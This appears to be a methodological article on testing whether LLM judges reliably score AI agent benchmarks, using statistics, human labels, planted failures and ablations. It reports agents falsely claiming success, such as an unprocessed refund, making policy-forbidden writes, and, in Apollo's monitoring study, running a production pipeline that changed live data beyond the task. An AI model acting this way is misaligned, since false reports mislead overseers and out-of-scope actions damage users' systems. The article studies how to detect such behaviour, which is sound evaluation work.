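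The judge agreed with database scoring on 56.2% of runs, but it would have agreed on 53.4% by passing every run. Kappa is about 0.07. The judge flagged 7.7% of the runs that database scoring marked as failures and 1.5% of those it marked as successes, so J, the difference between the two rates, is about 0.06.

The judge's agreement with database scoring ranged from 48.8% for GPT-4.1 mini on airline tasks to 68.3% for GPT-4.1 on retail tasks. Most of that range probably reflects how often the agents succeeded rather than how well the judge evaluated each domain, because a judge that passes nearly everything agrees with database scoring whenever the agent succeeds.

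A judge like this also leaves only a small gap between two agents' scores on a leaderboard. The paper gives no separate pass rates for the two agents, but each made 1,080 runs and the judge failed 95 runs in total. Their pass rates could therefore differ by at most 8.8 points, and only if all 95 failures belonged to one agent. If J were 0.06 for both agents, a true gap of 20 points would shrink to 1.2 points in the judge's scores.

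### What people found in 120 of the runs

Database scoring isn't always correct, although everything above assumes it is. So Im and a colleague labelled 120 runs without seeing the answer key, the agent's name or any evaluator's verdict. They judged whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether the agent was right to change the database or leave it alone. Im calls the last of these commitment correctness.

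In 11 of the 120 runs, the agent made a write that the policy forbade. The judge passed all 11, whether or not it had the policy document. Im had shortened the longest transcripts, affecting 57 of the 120 runs, which may have removed evidence the judge needed. With full transcripts, the judge still passed 10 of the 11 without the policy and all 11 with it.

The write check caught all 11, but it tests only whether the agent made a write, not whether the write was correct. The annotators found 53 wrong commitment decisions, and the write check missed 29 of them. In 25 of those 29, the task called for a write and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. On the Mei Davis task, for example, the write check would pass an agent that returned the office chair instead of the water bottle. Database scoring caught 40 of the 53, but it needs the complete correct outcome for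 every task, while the write check needs only a yes or no on whether the task calls for a write.

The judge also missed cases where something should have happened and didn't. In one retail run, the agent prepared a legitimate change to an order, which an experimental safety check had to approve. The check, also a language model, received only the first 800 characters of each message. The order's status was at character 950, so the check rejected the change five times and the order stayed as it was. Database scoring failed the run, but the judge read a polite conversation and passed it.

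### Does a stronger judge help?

Im had two stronger models judge the same 120 runs with full transcripts. The last column below is Youden's J for whether the agent handled the request correctly, calculated from Im's weighted error rates:

| Evaluator | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Wrong commitment decisions caught (of 53) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) | J on task correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
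| GPT-4.1 mini, no policy | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4.1, no policy | 9 | 14 | 4 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1, with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | 6 | 34 | 11 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 | 0.26 |
| Write check | 0 | 24 | 2 | 0.47 |
| Database scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 | 0.64 |

GPT-5.6 Sol is much better than the GPT-4.1 models, and without the policy its J is about the same as the write check's. That doesn't make the two interchangeable. Sol caught 10 more wrong commitment decisions but passed over half of the forbidden writes. (With only 11 cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 23% to 83%.)

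With the policy document, Sol passed none of the forbidden writes, but it also failed 40 of the 55 runs the annotators considered fully correct, and its J fell from 0.46 to 0.26. Testing this judge only on known violations would make it look nearly perfect.

Some of those 40 failures may come from the judge applying a stricter standard rather than misreading the conversations. The annotators had agreed to judge compliance at the end of the conversation, so an agent that broke a rule and then corrected itself still counted as compliant. A judge given the full policy could reasonably fail such a run. Either way, the judge's pass rate would be badly wrong by the annotators' standard.

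The results don't show that a line of code is as good as a strong judge in general. The write check uses the answer key to determine whether a task calls for a write, and no judge received that information. Both annotators worked at the same company, and one of them designed the study. The agents are older models, and the judges all come from OpenAI. The difference in accuracy between Sol and the write check has a wide interval, from 14 points in the write check's favour to 8 in Sol's. These limitations still don't easily explain the failure to recognise forbidden writes, because the GPT-4.1 models repeated it in every configuration.

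### The score for always answering "compliant"

Every method judged policy compliance less accurately than a rule that labels every run "compliant", which would match the annotators' final labels 68.8% of the time after weighting. The two versions of the GPT-4.1 mini judge reached about 67%, database scoring 65.3%, and the write check 59.5%. Sol reached 59.9% without the policy and 46.0% with it.

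A judge's labels can be useful even if its accuracy falls below that baseline. Suppose 31.2% of runs break the policy, and a judge catches half of the violations and correctly clears 70% of the compliant runs. Its accuracy is 0.312 × 0.5 + 0.688 × 0.7, or about 64%, which is below the baseline. But its J is 0.2, while always answering "compliant" gives a J of zero. The baseline mainly shows that an accuracy of 67% means little when always answering "compliant" would score 69%.

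On task correctness, the GPT-4.1 mini judge without the policy also barely beat always answering "correct", matching 58.4% of the labels when the constant answer would match 56.8%. Database scoring reached 81.8%.

The two people agreed on compliance in only 65% of runs, so they met to settle the criterion and labelled everything again. Raw agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, stayed at about 0.31 because both now answered "compliant" more often and so agreed more by chance. They then met to resolve the remaining disagreements. If two people who have read the same policy differ on a quarter of the runs, a judge's poor score is partly due to an unclear criterion.

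Database scoring misses policy violations, such as a skipped confirmation, when the final database state is correct. Im cites an earlier study of the airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed the database violated the policy even though the final state was correct. Another audit, of the original τ-bench, found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the runs scored as successes. That audit relied partly on LLM judges, so its upper figures may include some of their mistakes.

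### Failures that sound like successes

A likely reason for judges' leniency is that a failed run can end with a convincing claim of success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 public τ²-Bench runs by eight newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 were what Advani calls false successes, in which the agent claims in its last message to have done something that never took effect. For example, an agent might say it has processed a $686 refund when the database contains no refund.

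Advani tested whether five judges, each with five kinds of prompt, could distinguish false successes from real ones. Performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65, even when the judge received the task's full specification. Confident phrases such as "successfully" raised a judge's completion score by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the agent had succeeded.

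The test was harder than judging a typical failed run because the 616 cases, by definition, exclude failures in which the agent admitted it couldn't help, which are easier to recognise. The judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also no longer the strongest available, and Im's results with Sol suggest newer ones would do somewhat better.

A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training. On a random split of the runs, it scored 0.934 with the closing messages and 0.924 without them, which suggests it did more than rediscover the patterns in those messages that Advani had used to identify the false successes. Training it required runs that a deterministic scorer had already marked as passes or failures, so it is better suited to monitoring a deployed agent than to replacing a benchmark's scorer.

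Judges that accept false claims of success can distort a leaderboard, because some models make these claims far more often than others. In Advani's data, they made up between 13% and 79% of a model's failures. Suppose two agents each fail 30% of their runs, with false successes making up 79% of one agent's failures and 13% of the other's. A judge that passes 80% of false successes but scores every other run correctly would give the first agent a pass rate of 89% and the second 73%, a 16-point gap even though both actually succeed in 70% of their runs.

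The share of failures that are false successes also varies by type of task. It was only 3% on the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer has its own tools and can see whether a repair worked.

### When the fixed rules are wrong

On τ²-Bench, database scoring came closer to people's labels of task correctness than any judge Im tried. On web tasks, the evidence favours judges. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected expert labels for 1,302 runs from five web benchmarks and compared them with the benchmarks' own rules and with 12 LLM judges. Li used the same collection to study judge error.

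The rules recognised only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful, and 83.8% of the runs they passed were real successes. For the best GPT-4o judge, the figures were 83.1% and 69.8%. For every 100 real successes:

| | Successes passed | Successes rejected | Failures passed | Total passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark rules | 56 | 44 | 11 | 67 |
| GPT-4o judge | 83 | 17 | 36 | 119 |

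The rules therefore reported about a third too few successes, and the judge about a fifth too many. All 12 judges over-reported success across the five benchmarks combined. These rates give the GPT-4o judge a higher J than the rules as long as agents succeed in fewer than about half of their runs. However, the results on long transcripts cited by Ameur and colleagues suggest that the judge's error rates may differ between agents.

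Rules can also put models in the wrong order. They ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o where the experts ranked GPT-4o higher.

*An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) offers further evidence for judges on the same runs. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, the success rates from the paper's new judge, WebJudge, differed from human ones by an average of 5.9 points, compared with 9.8 for the rules and 8.1 for an existing judge. With o4-mini, WebJudge seldom passed a failed run but rejected many successful ones, so its success rates were further from the human ones than with GPT-4o.

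Web tasks and τ²-Bench probably differ because of how many outcomes are acceptable. A return or an exchange in a customer-service benchmark often has one correct final database state. A request to find a suitable second-hand phone may have several good answers, and a rule that checks for one listing will reject the others.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found that 23 of those verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases, the agent had done the task but the scorer's rules rejected the result. The other seven tasks were impossible as set up. In one, the agent had to show the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery, and another led to a dead search engine and then a CAPTCHA.

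On WebArena, scorers rejected correct work in 5 of 23 cases, including one where the agent listed the right five book recommendations. On WorkArena, which checks specific records and fields in business software, the reviewers found no scoring errors in 24 runs, but with so few runs the true error rate could still be above 10%.

Lù and colleagues' 44% is the share of successes that were rejected, while Dong and colleagues' 10.7% is the share of recorded failures that were wrong, so the two figures can't be compared directly. If agents truly succeed in 300 of 1,000 runs, rules with the error rates in the table would reject 132 successes and record 800 failures in total, so about 17% of the recorded failures would be wrong. That is still higher than 10.7%, but Dong and colleagues drew a different mix of tasks and counted impossible ones separately.

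The audit covers only failures, so it can't show how often the rules pass bad work. It also depends partly on LLM judges. Two models from different companies labelled all 150 runs, and people reviewed 104, including every run where the models disagreed. The labels on the other 46 come from the models alone.

### When two scorers share a mistake

A deterministic scorer can also apply its answer key exactly and still give a wrong score, because the key itself is wrong. Princeton HAL, a project that runs agent leaderboards, warns on its *Benchmark* page for the original τ-bench airline tasks that 24 of the 50 have known faults in their grading or wording. Its cleaned version keeps only the other 26. The faults HAL lists as removed include answer keys that cancel flights the policy forbids cancelling, so an agent that correctly refuses such a request fails.

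If τ²-Bench still contained a key like that, Im's write check would make the same mistake as database scoring because both rely on the key, and their agreement would wrongly look like confirmation. The human labels suggest that this was uncommon in Im's study, since database scoring failed only 1 of 22 runs that the annotators confirmed as correct refusals.

An LLM judge can make the same mistake as a deterministic rule without seeing the rule's code. Braintrust's *Behavior scoring vs output scoring for coding agents* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to fix bugs in Django, a web framework, and had to locate code only with a vector-search tool, not with search commands such as `grep`. Braintrust, which sells evaluation software, used both a deterministic rule and an LLM judge to score whether the model followed this search restriction.

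An early version of the rule flagged a run if `grep` or a similar command appeared anywhere in it. It flagged nine runs, but only two had broken the restriction. In five of the others, the agent had run the tests, which the restriction allowed, and used `grep` to pick out the lines showing whether they passed. The judge flagged those five runs too, because its instructions also listed the commands without distinguishing searches of the code from searches of test results.

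The rule and the judge agreed on 93% of runs. For two scorers that give yes-or-no labels, agreement depends on their error rates and on how often they are wrong together:

agreement = 1 − error₁ − error₂ + 2 × (share of runs on which both are wrong)

Each setting in Braintrust's final experiment had 30 runs. If the early version also had 30, the rule was wrong on 7 and the judge on 5 of the same 7. The formula gives 1 − 7/30 − 5/30 + 10/30 = 28/30, or 93% agreement. The rule's accuracy would be 77% and the judge's 83%, so they would agree with each other more often than either was right. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would also miss the problem, because it would be about 0.83 even though five of the judge's seven flags were false. Braintrust found the mistake by reading the transcripts.

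Disagreements between the scorers exposed flaws in the judge's instructions and in the specification. In one setting Braintrust tested, software blocked every forbidden search before it ran. The deterministic rule gave the agent 100% for compliance, but the LLM judge gave it 53% because the judge counted blocked attempts as violations. Braintrust corrected the judge's instructions. Another disagreement, of 20 points, arose because the specification didn't cover edge cases, such as using `grep` on a file the agent had already found. Adding a table with an explicit decision for each case removed nearly all of that disagreement.

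After these changes, the two scorers agreed on 89 of 90 runs. In the remaining run, the agent used `grep` three times in a permitted way and once in a forbidden way. The rule checked all four commands and failed the run, while the judge missed the forbidden one and passed it. Braintrust cautions that the high agreement shows only that the restriction is now clear enough for both scorers to apply it the same way, not that it is the right restriction.

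## How can a designer test whether a judged dimension carries signal?

Two scorers that agree can share a mistake, and a ranking that changes when the judge is dropped doesn't prove the judge wrong. No single test settles whether a judged dimension carries signal, but six tests together can rule out most of the alternatives. Suppose a benchmark built on the Mei Davis task has a judged dimension for whether the agent got the customer's confirmation:

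| Test | What a poor result shows | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Grade the same transcripts again | Verdicts change by chance | The judge may be consistently wrong |
| 2. Swap the judge | Models' scores depend on which judge grades them | The judges may share a bias |
| 3. Compare with blind human labels for each model | The judge is inaccurate, or less accurate on some models | The sample may contain too few rare failures |
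| 4. Compare with a trivial rule | The judge adds nothing to a few lines of code | Both may miss the same failures |
| 5. Plant known failures | The judge overlooks that kind of failure | Natural failures may be harder to spot |
| 6. Remove the dimension from the ranking | The judge's labels move models no more than shuffled labels do | The labels may reflect bias rather than behaviour |

The first two tests need no human labels, so they can screen out a bad judge before reviewers spend any time on it. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar protocol with a decision rule for each stage, tested on an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Setting the rules in advance is sensible because almost any result can look acceptable afterwards. The paper also states that the early stages don't validate a judge. No dental hygiene expert had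 graded the coach's answers, so the judges that passed the screening could all be wrong in the same way.

### Grading the same transcripts again

The designer should first check that the judge actually graded everything twice. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) collected about 350,000 judgments of chat answers, and 99.8% of the repeat gradings were at first identical because the software that relayed requests to the models had stored the first response and returned it again. Some judges also returned empty verdicts because the output limit left no room for their reasoning. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats such problems as a separate part of reliability, and records whether the software could read each verdict and how it handled the ones it couldn't.

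A designer can start by having the judge grade the same few hundred transcripts three times, on different days. The flip-rate studies found that individual verdicts can change a lot while the average barely changes, so the designer should compare how much each model's average changes between runs with the gap between that model and those ranked next to it. On *MÖVE*, the changes and the gaps were about the same size.

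*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) also tests the judge's stability before comparing it with people. It measures how consistent the verdicts are and how well they separate good work from bad. If the verdicts are inconsistent but still separate good work from bad, this suggests that the judge is too sensitive to the prompt, which a designer can fix. Poor separation suggests that the model is unsuitable as a judge.

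To learn anything about the judge, the designer has to vary the judging. Some reliability statistics from educational testing need only one grading, but they measure how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers, which depends largely on the answers. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives an example in which the statistic was 0.52 and would have been the same for a scorer that never made a mistake.

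### Swapping the judge

For this test, several plausible judges grade every transcript from every model. The designer can then split the variation in scores into parts:

- The model part is how well an agent does on average, which is what a leaderboard tries to measure.
- The judge part is how strict a judge is with every model.
- The model-by-judge part is how much harsher or kinder a judge is to one model than to the others.
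- The model-by-task part is how much better or worse an agent does on one task than its average and the task's difficulty would predict.
- The residual is everything else, including random changes in verdicts.

There are also parts for the task and for the combination of task and judge, but these affect all models equally and cancel when models are compared.

Uniform strictness also cancels out when agents are compared. Suppose one judge gives Agent A 80 points and Agent B 74. A second judge is 10 points stricter with everyone and gives them 70 and 64, so Agent A still leads by 6. A third judge agrees with the first except that it takes 10 points off Agent A for its chatty style. The scores are then 70 and 74, so Agent B leads by 4.

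*CyclicJudge* (2026) found that differences between judges accounted for over 94% of the variance in a model's score on MT-Bench at the default setting. If most of that variance comes from some judges being uniformly stricter than others across all models, it affects rankings much less than absolute scores.

Anand uses a formula from generalizability theory, a method developed for educational tests, to calculate how reliably a benchmark separates models:

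reliability = M / [M + MJ/j + MT/t + R/(j × t)]

M, MJ, MT and R are the variances of the model, model-by-judge, model-by-task and residual parts, and j and t are the numbers of judges and tasks. A reliability of 1 means all the variation in average scores comes from real differences between the models, at least as this pool of judges measures those differences.

Suppose that on a 100-point scale the variances are 16 for model, 9 for model by judge, 200 for model by task and 300 for the residual:

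| Judges | Tasks | Model by judge | Model by task | Residual | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 16/30 = 0.53 |
| 1 | 400 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 16/26.25 = 0.61 |
| 3 | 100 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 16/22 = 0.73 |

Quadrupling the number of tasks helps little because it doesn't reduce the 9 points of model-by-judge variance. With one judge, reliability can never exceed 16/(16 + 9), or 0.64, however many tasks the benchmark has. Three judges do better with 300 gradings per model than one judge with 400, and they need only a quarter as many agent runs. If the models' true scores and the errors are both normally distributed, the original design puts about 76% of pairs of models in the right order, compared with 79% for one judge with four times the tasks and 83% for three judges with the original tasks.

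The same numbers give the smallest gap between two models that stands out from the noise at the 95% level:

smallest detectable gap = 1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

The error variance is the sum of the three middle columns in the table, so the smallest detectable gaps are 10.4, 8.9 and 6.8 points. Anand prefers the smallest detectable gap to the reliability because it doesn't require estimating the model variance, which is very uncertain when a benchmark compares only a few dozen models.

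If each agent attempts each task only once, adding judges can't average out the agent's luck, because every judge reads the same run. The luck is then counted as model-by-task variance. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues show in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* that a fixed number of runs is best spread over as many tasks as possible. When tasks differ in difficulty much more than repeated runs of one task differ in outcome, 100 tasks with 4 runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each.

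Anand measured these parts for 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each). With nine judges in the pool, the highest reliability one judge could reach was 0.60 on MT-Bench and 0.79 on Arena-Hard, another set of chat questions. Without three unusual judges in that pool, including a deliberately weak one, the figures rose to 0.80 and 0.92. A reliability figure therefore means little unless the designer says which judges were in the pool. Reliability also depends on the models on the leaderboard, since one terrible model adds a lot of model variance without making the top three easier to separate.

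How a judge is asked can matter more than how many judges there are. On matched MT-Bench questions, replacing a generic rubric with the benchmark's own instructions, scale and reference answers cut the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 from 18 to 3. Asking which of two answers was better almost removed the model-by-judge variance, and a single judge could reach a reliability of 0.99. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so this format requires judging each pair in both orders. These results all come from chat answers and may not hold for long agent transcripts.

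A bias that all the judges share actually raises reliability, because the formula counts it as a real difference between models.

### Does the verdict follow from the rubric?

Another test that needs no human labels is to have a judge score several factors and give an overall verdict, then measure how far the verdict follows from those scores. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) call this schematic adherence in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*. They used Arena-Hard Auto, in which a judge compares answers to 500 difficult chat requests, with a rubric of five factors: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style.

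The test fits an equation that predicts the verdict from the factor scores:

verdict = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + error

A second version adds squares and products of the factors, in case the judge combines them nonlinearly. Schematic adherence is the R² (the share of the variation in verdicts that the factors explain) of the better-fitting version.

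The factors left 26.2% of the variation unexplained for GPT-4o mini, 44.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 51.9% for QwQ-32B with reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, they left up to 90.5% unexplained, so that judge's rubric-based explanation of its verdict would be nearly worthless.

Unexplained variation isn't necessarily noise. A judge might reasonably prefer an answer for something the rubric leaves out, and random errors in the factor scores also lower the R². High adherence can mislead too, because if a judge forms a general impression and copies it into every factor, the factors will predict the verdict very well without measuring five different things. Feuer and colleagues also found signs of this, with rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of factors.

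Feuer and colleagues also warn about converting verdicts into Elo ratings, which rank models from their wins and losses. After the conversion, the factors explained 99.8% of the variation, and they argue that Elo hides the judge's inconsistency. The warning seems right for leaderboard readers, but the fit would also improve if errors in individual verdicts averaged out, so the better fit doesn't show that the ranking is wrong.

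On many agent benchmarks, code combines the dimension scores, so the composite follows the stated weights exactly. Checking how the dimensions correlate is therefore more useful than checking the weighting. If the judge lowers an agent's scores for communication, efficiency and tool use whenever the agent skips a confirmation, the composite counts one failure several times.

### Human labels, one model at a time

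People labelling transcripts should see neither the judge's verdict nor the name of the model. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) used LLM scanners to look for broken tools, leaked answers and similar problems. Reviewers could read the scanners' output while labelling the 742 test transcripts. This helped them find problems they would probably have missed, but it may also have drawn their labels towards the scanners', which would make the scanners look more accurate. A good compromise is to have reviewers label each transcript before they see the judge's evidence, let them revise the label afterwards, and keep both versions.

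At least two people should label some of the same transcripts. DeShong and colleagues propose keeping a judge if its agreement with experts is indistinguishable from the experts' agreement with each other. This comparison is useful, but with a small sample almost any judge will pass because the intervals are too wide to show a difference.

The labels have to cover each graded model separately, since a judge can be accurate on average and still favour one of them. Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's J for each model and an interval for the difference. For the Mistral Large judge, the difference between the two models was 0.289 on biology questions (interval 0.125 to 0.456), which is clear evidence of unequal error. On maths questions, it was 0.119 and the interval just included zero. But the judge's raw scores also put the wrong model ahead on maths, so an interval that includes zero doesn't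 rule out unequal error.

Such intervals are wide unless the sample is large. With a sensitivity of 0.80, a specificity of 0.95, and 100 true cases and 100 non-cases from each of two models, the difference in J has a margin of about ±0.13. For a rare behaviour, the designer should check specificity in particular. Even 500 compliant runs per model give a margin of about ±2.7 points on the difference in specificity, and a difference of 3 points was enough to hide a threefold gap between the careful and careless agents.

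### Sampling a rare behaviour

If 1% of transcripts contain a skipped confirmation, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing none. It takes about 300 transcripts for a 95% chance of including at least one. Reviewers can also miss violations, which increases the sample needed. Mohl and colleagues calculate that ruling out a violation rate of 5% takes about 75 clean transcripts if human reviewers catch 80% of violations, and about 120 if the reviewer is a scanner that catches only half.

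Sampling transcripts in groups, according to what the judges said about them, is much more efficient. Take the earlier example of two judges that each have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 and label 10,000 transcripts at 1% prevalence. People could label all the transcripts that both judges flagged and 200 from each of the other two groups:

| Group | Transcripts | Labelled by people | Violations found | Each label stands for | Estimated violations |
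|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges flag | 106 | 106 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| Only one judge flags | 958 | 200 | 4 | 4.8 | 19 |
| Neither flags | 8,936 | 200 | 0 | 44.7 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 506 | 85 | | 100 |

This sample of 506 contains 85 violations, while a random sample of the same size would have contained about 5. The weights in the fifth column correct for the uneven sampling. Without them, the violation rate would appear to be 85/506, or 17%, instead of 1%. The first judge's sensitivity would also look too high. If the judge flagged two of the four disputed violations, its unweighted sensitivity is 83/85, or 98%, but its weighted sensitivity is 90%.

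This works even if the judges' flags are inaccurate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about grouping answers by a model's confidence. The estimate is valid there because sampling within each group is random and the weights match the group sizes. Accurate flags only make the sample more efficient. In a simulation in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), a grouped sample of 600 texts estimated recall (sensitivity) with a spread of 0.014, compared with 0.034 for a random sample of the same size.

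The unflagged group is the hardest to check. Even with no violations found among 200 transcripts, the violation rate could still be about 1.5%, which would mean 133 missed violations among the 8,936. The first judge's sensitivity could then be as low as 39%. To be fairly sure that the group contains no more than ten violations, people would have to read about 2,700 transcripts and find none.

Audits often concentrate on the flags. In a pilot audit of passages from company filings, reported in *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026), people checked 120 of the 223 passages that the models marked as positive, 21 of the 37 other passages that got at least one positive vote, and 59 of the 1,740 that got none. That design gives a good estimate of how many flags are correct but a much weaker one of how many cases the models missed.

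### Beating a trivial rule

The judge should do better than the simplest code that could plausibly score the same dimension. For confirmations, that code might look for "yes", "ok" or "confirm" in the customer's last message before the return. Im's write check on τ²-Bench was a baseline of this kind, and it matched or beat most of the judges.

Both scorers should label the same transcripts, so that the comparison depends only on those where one is right and the other wrong. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test for comparing two agents on the same tasks, and it works for two scorers as well:

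χ² = (|a − b| − 1)² / (a + b)

Suppose people have labelled a set of skipped confirmations, and the judge catches 30 that the rule misses, while the rule catches 12 that the judge misses. McNemar's test with continuity correction gives (30 − 12 − 1)²/(30 + 12), or about 6.9. This is above the usual threshold of 3.84, so the judge's higher sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance. Repeating the test on compliant runs compares false alarms. A single test on all transcripts would favour a rule that never flags anything, because most runs are compliant.

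*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) compared LLM judges against eight coded rules on a simulated support desk. The rules easily beat a judge that read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, but they lost to the same language model when it read every step. Mohammadi later wrote another rule for a fault the original eight had missed. It caught all 50 examples and raised no false alarms on the scripted clean runs, but it also flagged 27 of 47 real-agent runs that the original rules had passed. A rule that scores perfectly on artificial transcripts may only be fitting the way they were made.

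### Planting known failures

A designer can plant a failure in the transcript of a correct run by making one change, then check whether the judge flags it. This avoids having to search for rare failures. In the Mei Davis task, for example, the designer could delete the agent's request for confirmation and the customer's answer but leave the return in place.

The judge must also grade the original transcript, as Mohammadi's experiment shows. A scripted agent completed 100 support cases correctly, and code produced 300 faulty versions, each with one fault, such as a refund without an eligibility check. Four of the six types of fault left the final reply unchanged. The judge that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs of these types. It flagged the clean originals at exactly the same rate because it was reading the same text, so its flags did not show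 that it could detect the faults.

Mohammadi therefore subtracts the flag rate on the clean originals from the flag rate on the faulty versions. The difference, called paired discrimination, is Youden's J calculated on matched transcripts. It was zero for the reply-only judge on these four fault types. When the same model read every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. A smaller model flagged 397 of the 400 transcripts, so it caught 99% of the faults but could not tell faulty runs from clean ones.

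For a rare behaviour, 100 clean runs with no false alarms aren't enough, because the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, with 1% prevalence and the step-reading judge's overall sensitivity of 86%, only about 19% of its flags would be correct. Lowering the upper limit to 0.5% would take about 740 clean runs without a false alarm.

The planted failures should also vary in wording. For one fault, Mohammadi added an invented promise to the reply, using one of four sentences. The step-reading judge caught the promise of a voucher all 8 times, but caught the other three sentences only once in 42 times. A designer who tested only the voucher sentence would have concluded that the judge was excellent at catching invented promises.

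Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) applied the method to more realistic material. Apollo, which develops monitors for AI agents, had a language model insert failures into real coding sessions, producing 2,904 transcripts. The failures covered exposed credentials, exposed personal data, ignored instructions, unwanted deletions and a broader group of security problems. Sixteen judges rated each transcript for severity from 1 to 10. They were told which type of failure to look for, but not whether or where it had been inserted.

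The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference ratings. The same judge's correlation could vary by about 0.15 between types of failure. Unwanted deletions were the easiest type for nearly every judge, and ignored instructions were the hardest for most. A judge's good results on one dimension are therefore weak evidence that it will do well on another.

Two of Apollo's examples show that adjusting for strictness isn't always enough. In one, an agent that only had to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production pipeline, which changed live data. The reference severity was 8. In the other, an agent saved a website token that was public by design, and the reference was 2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave both a 2, and GPT-5.5 gave both a 7. One judge is plainly stricter, but neither separated the serious failure from the trivial one. (Apollo chose these examples to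 illustrate disagreement, so they aren't typical.)

The reference ratings came from a set of language models that had been told what the planted failure was. Apollo Research adjusted this process until it matched its staff's view in 99 of 100 cases, but acknowledges that the judges may score well partly because they share the reference models' habits. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 agreed with each other more closely than either agreed with the reference. The presence of a planted failure is usually certain, but its severity is still a matter of judgement.

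Severity is still worth recording, because a judge that misses only trivial failures is much better than one that misses dangerous ones. For this reason, *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) assigns each planted error in a medical-records agent to one of four levels of potential harm.

Planted failures can also show whether the judge makes more errors on some agents than on others. The designer can insert the same failure into runs by each agent, then compare how often the judge catches it and how often it wrongly reports it in the original runs. If the judge catches 90% of the planted failures in Agent A's transcripts and 60% in Agent B's, Agent B's writing or the length of its runs probably makes them harder to detect.

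The main limitation of planted failures is that natural ones may look different. When a language model ran Mohammadi's support desk, the coded rules flagged 13 of its 60 runs, all because the agent stopped too early. The step-reading judge flagged 6 of those 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops. In the seven it missed, the agent ended with a reply that sounded as if it resolved the issue, which the planting code never produced. Passing a planted test is therefore best treated as a minimum requirement.

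### Giving the ablation something to compare with

Judge ablation comes last because its result is hard to interpret alone, as CrucibleBench found. Three comparisons make it much more informative.

A designer can first check whether a model's shift could be due to chance, using a bootstrap like CrucibleBench's that redraws tasks and keeps all the models' runs on each task together. The shift is convincing only if it goes in the same direction in nearly all redraws. The textbook error formula for percentages is a risky shortcut. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek found that repeated runs varied more than that formula predicts, although the order of the agents stayed almost the same.

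Another good check is to enter the same model twice under different names. Anand did this for 12 systems by generating new answers with identical settings. Any gap between the copies must come from noise, so a dimension that often separates them can't be trusted to separate different models.

The second comparison is with the removal of each deterministic dimension. In the earlier hypothetical benchmark, Agent B led by 1.4 points, with weights of 0.4 for task success, 0.4 for valid tool calls and 0.2 for judged policy compliance. The remaining weights are rescaled after each removal:

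| Dimension removed | Result | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | B leads by 1.4 | |
| Policy compliance (judged) | A leads by 2.0 | 3.4 points |
| Task success | B leads by 5.0 | 3.6 points |
| Valid tool calls | B leads by 2.3 | 0.9 points |

Removing the judge reverses the order, but removing task success, the code-scored dimension, changes the gap slightly more, so the reversal is not evidence against the judge.

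In the third comparison, the designer randomly shuffles the judge's labels among the models within each task, keeping the labels for each model's runs together. This preserves how often the judge flags runs on each task but removes any connection between the labels and the models. Repeating the shuffle and recomputing the ranking a thousand times shows how the dimension would affect the ranking if it carried no information about the models.

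Suppose the 15-point gap in policy compliance comes from 200 tasks. The judge passes only Agent B on 60 tasks, passes only Agent A on 30, and gives both agents the same label on the other 110. For each of the 90 tasks where the labels differ, shuffling is like tossing a coin to decide which agent gets the pass. Only about 2 in 1,000 shuffles would produce a gap of 15 points or more in either direction, so the labels almost certainly depend on which agent did the task.

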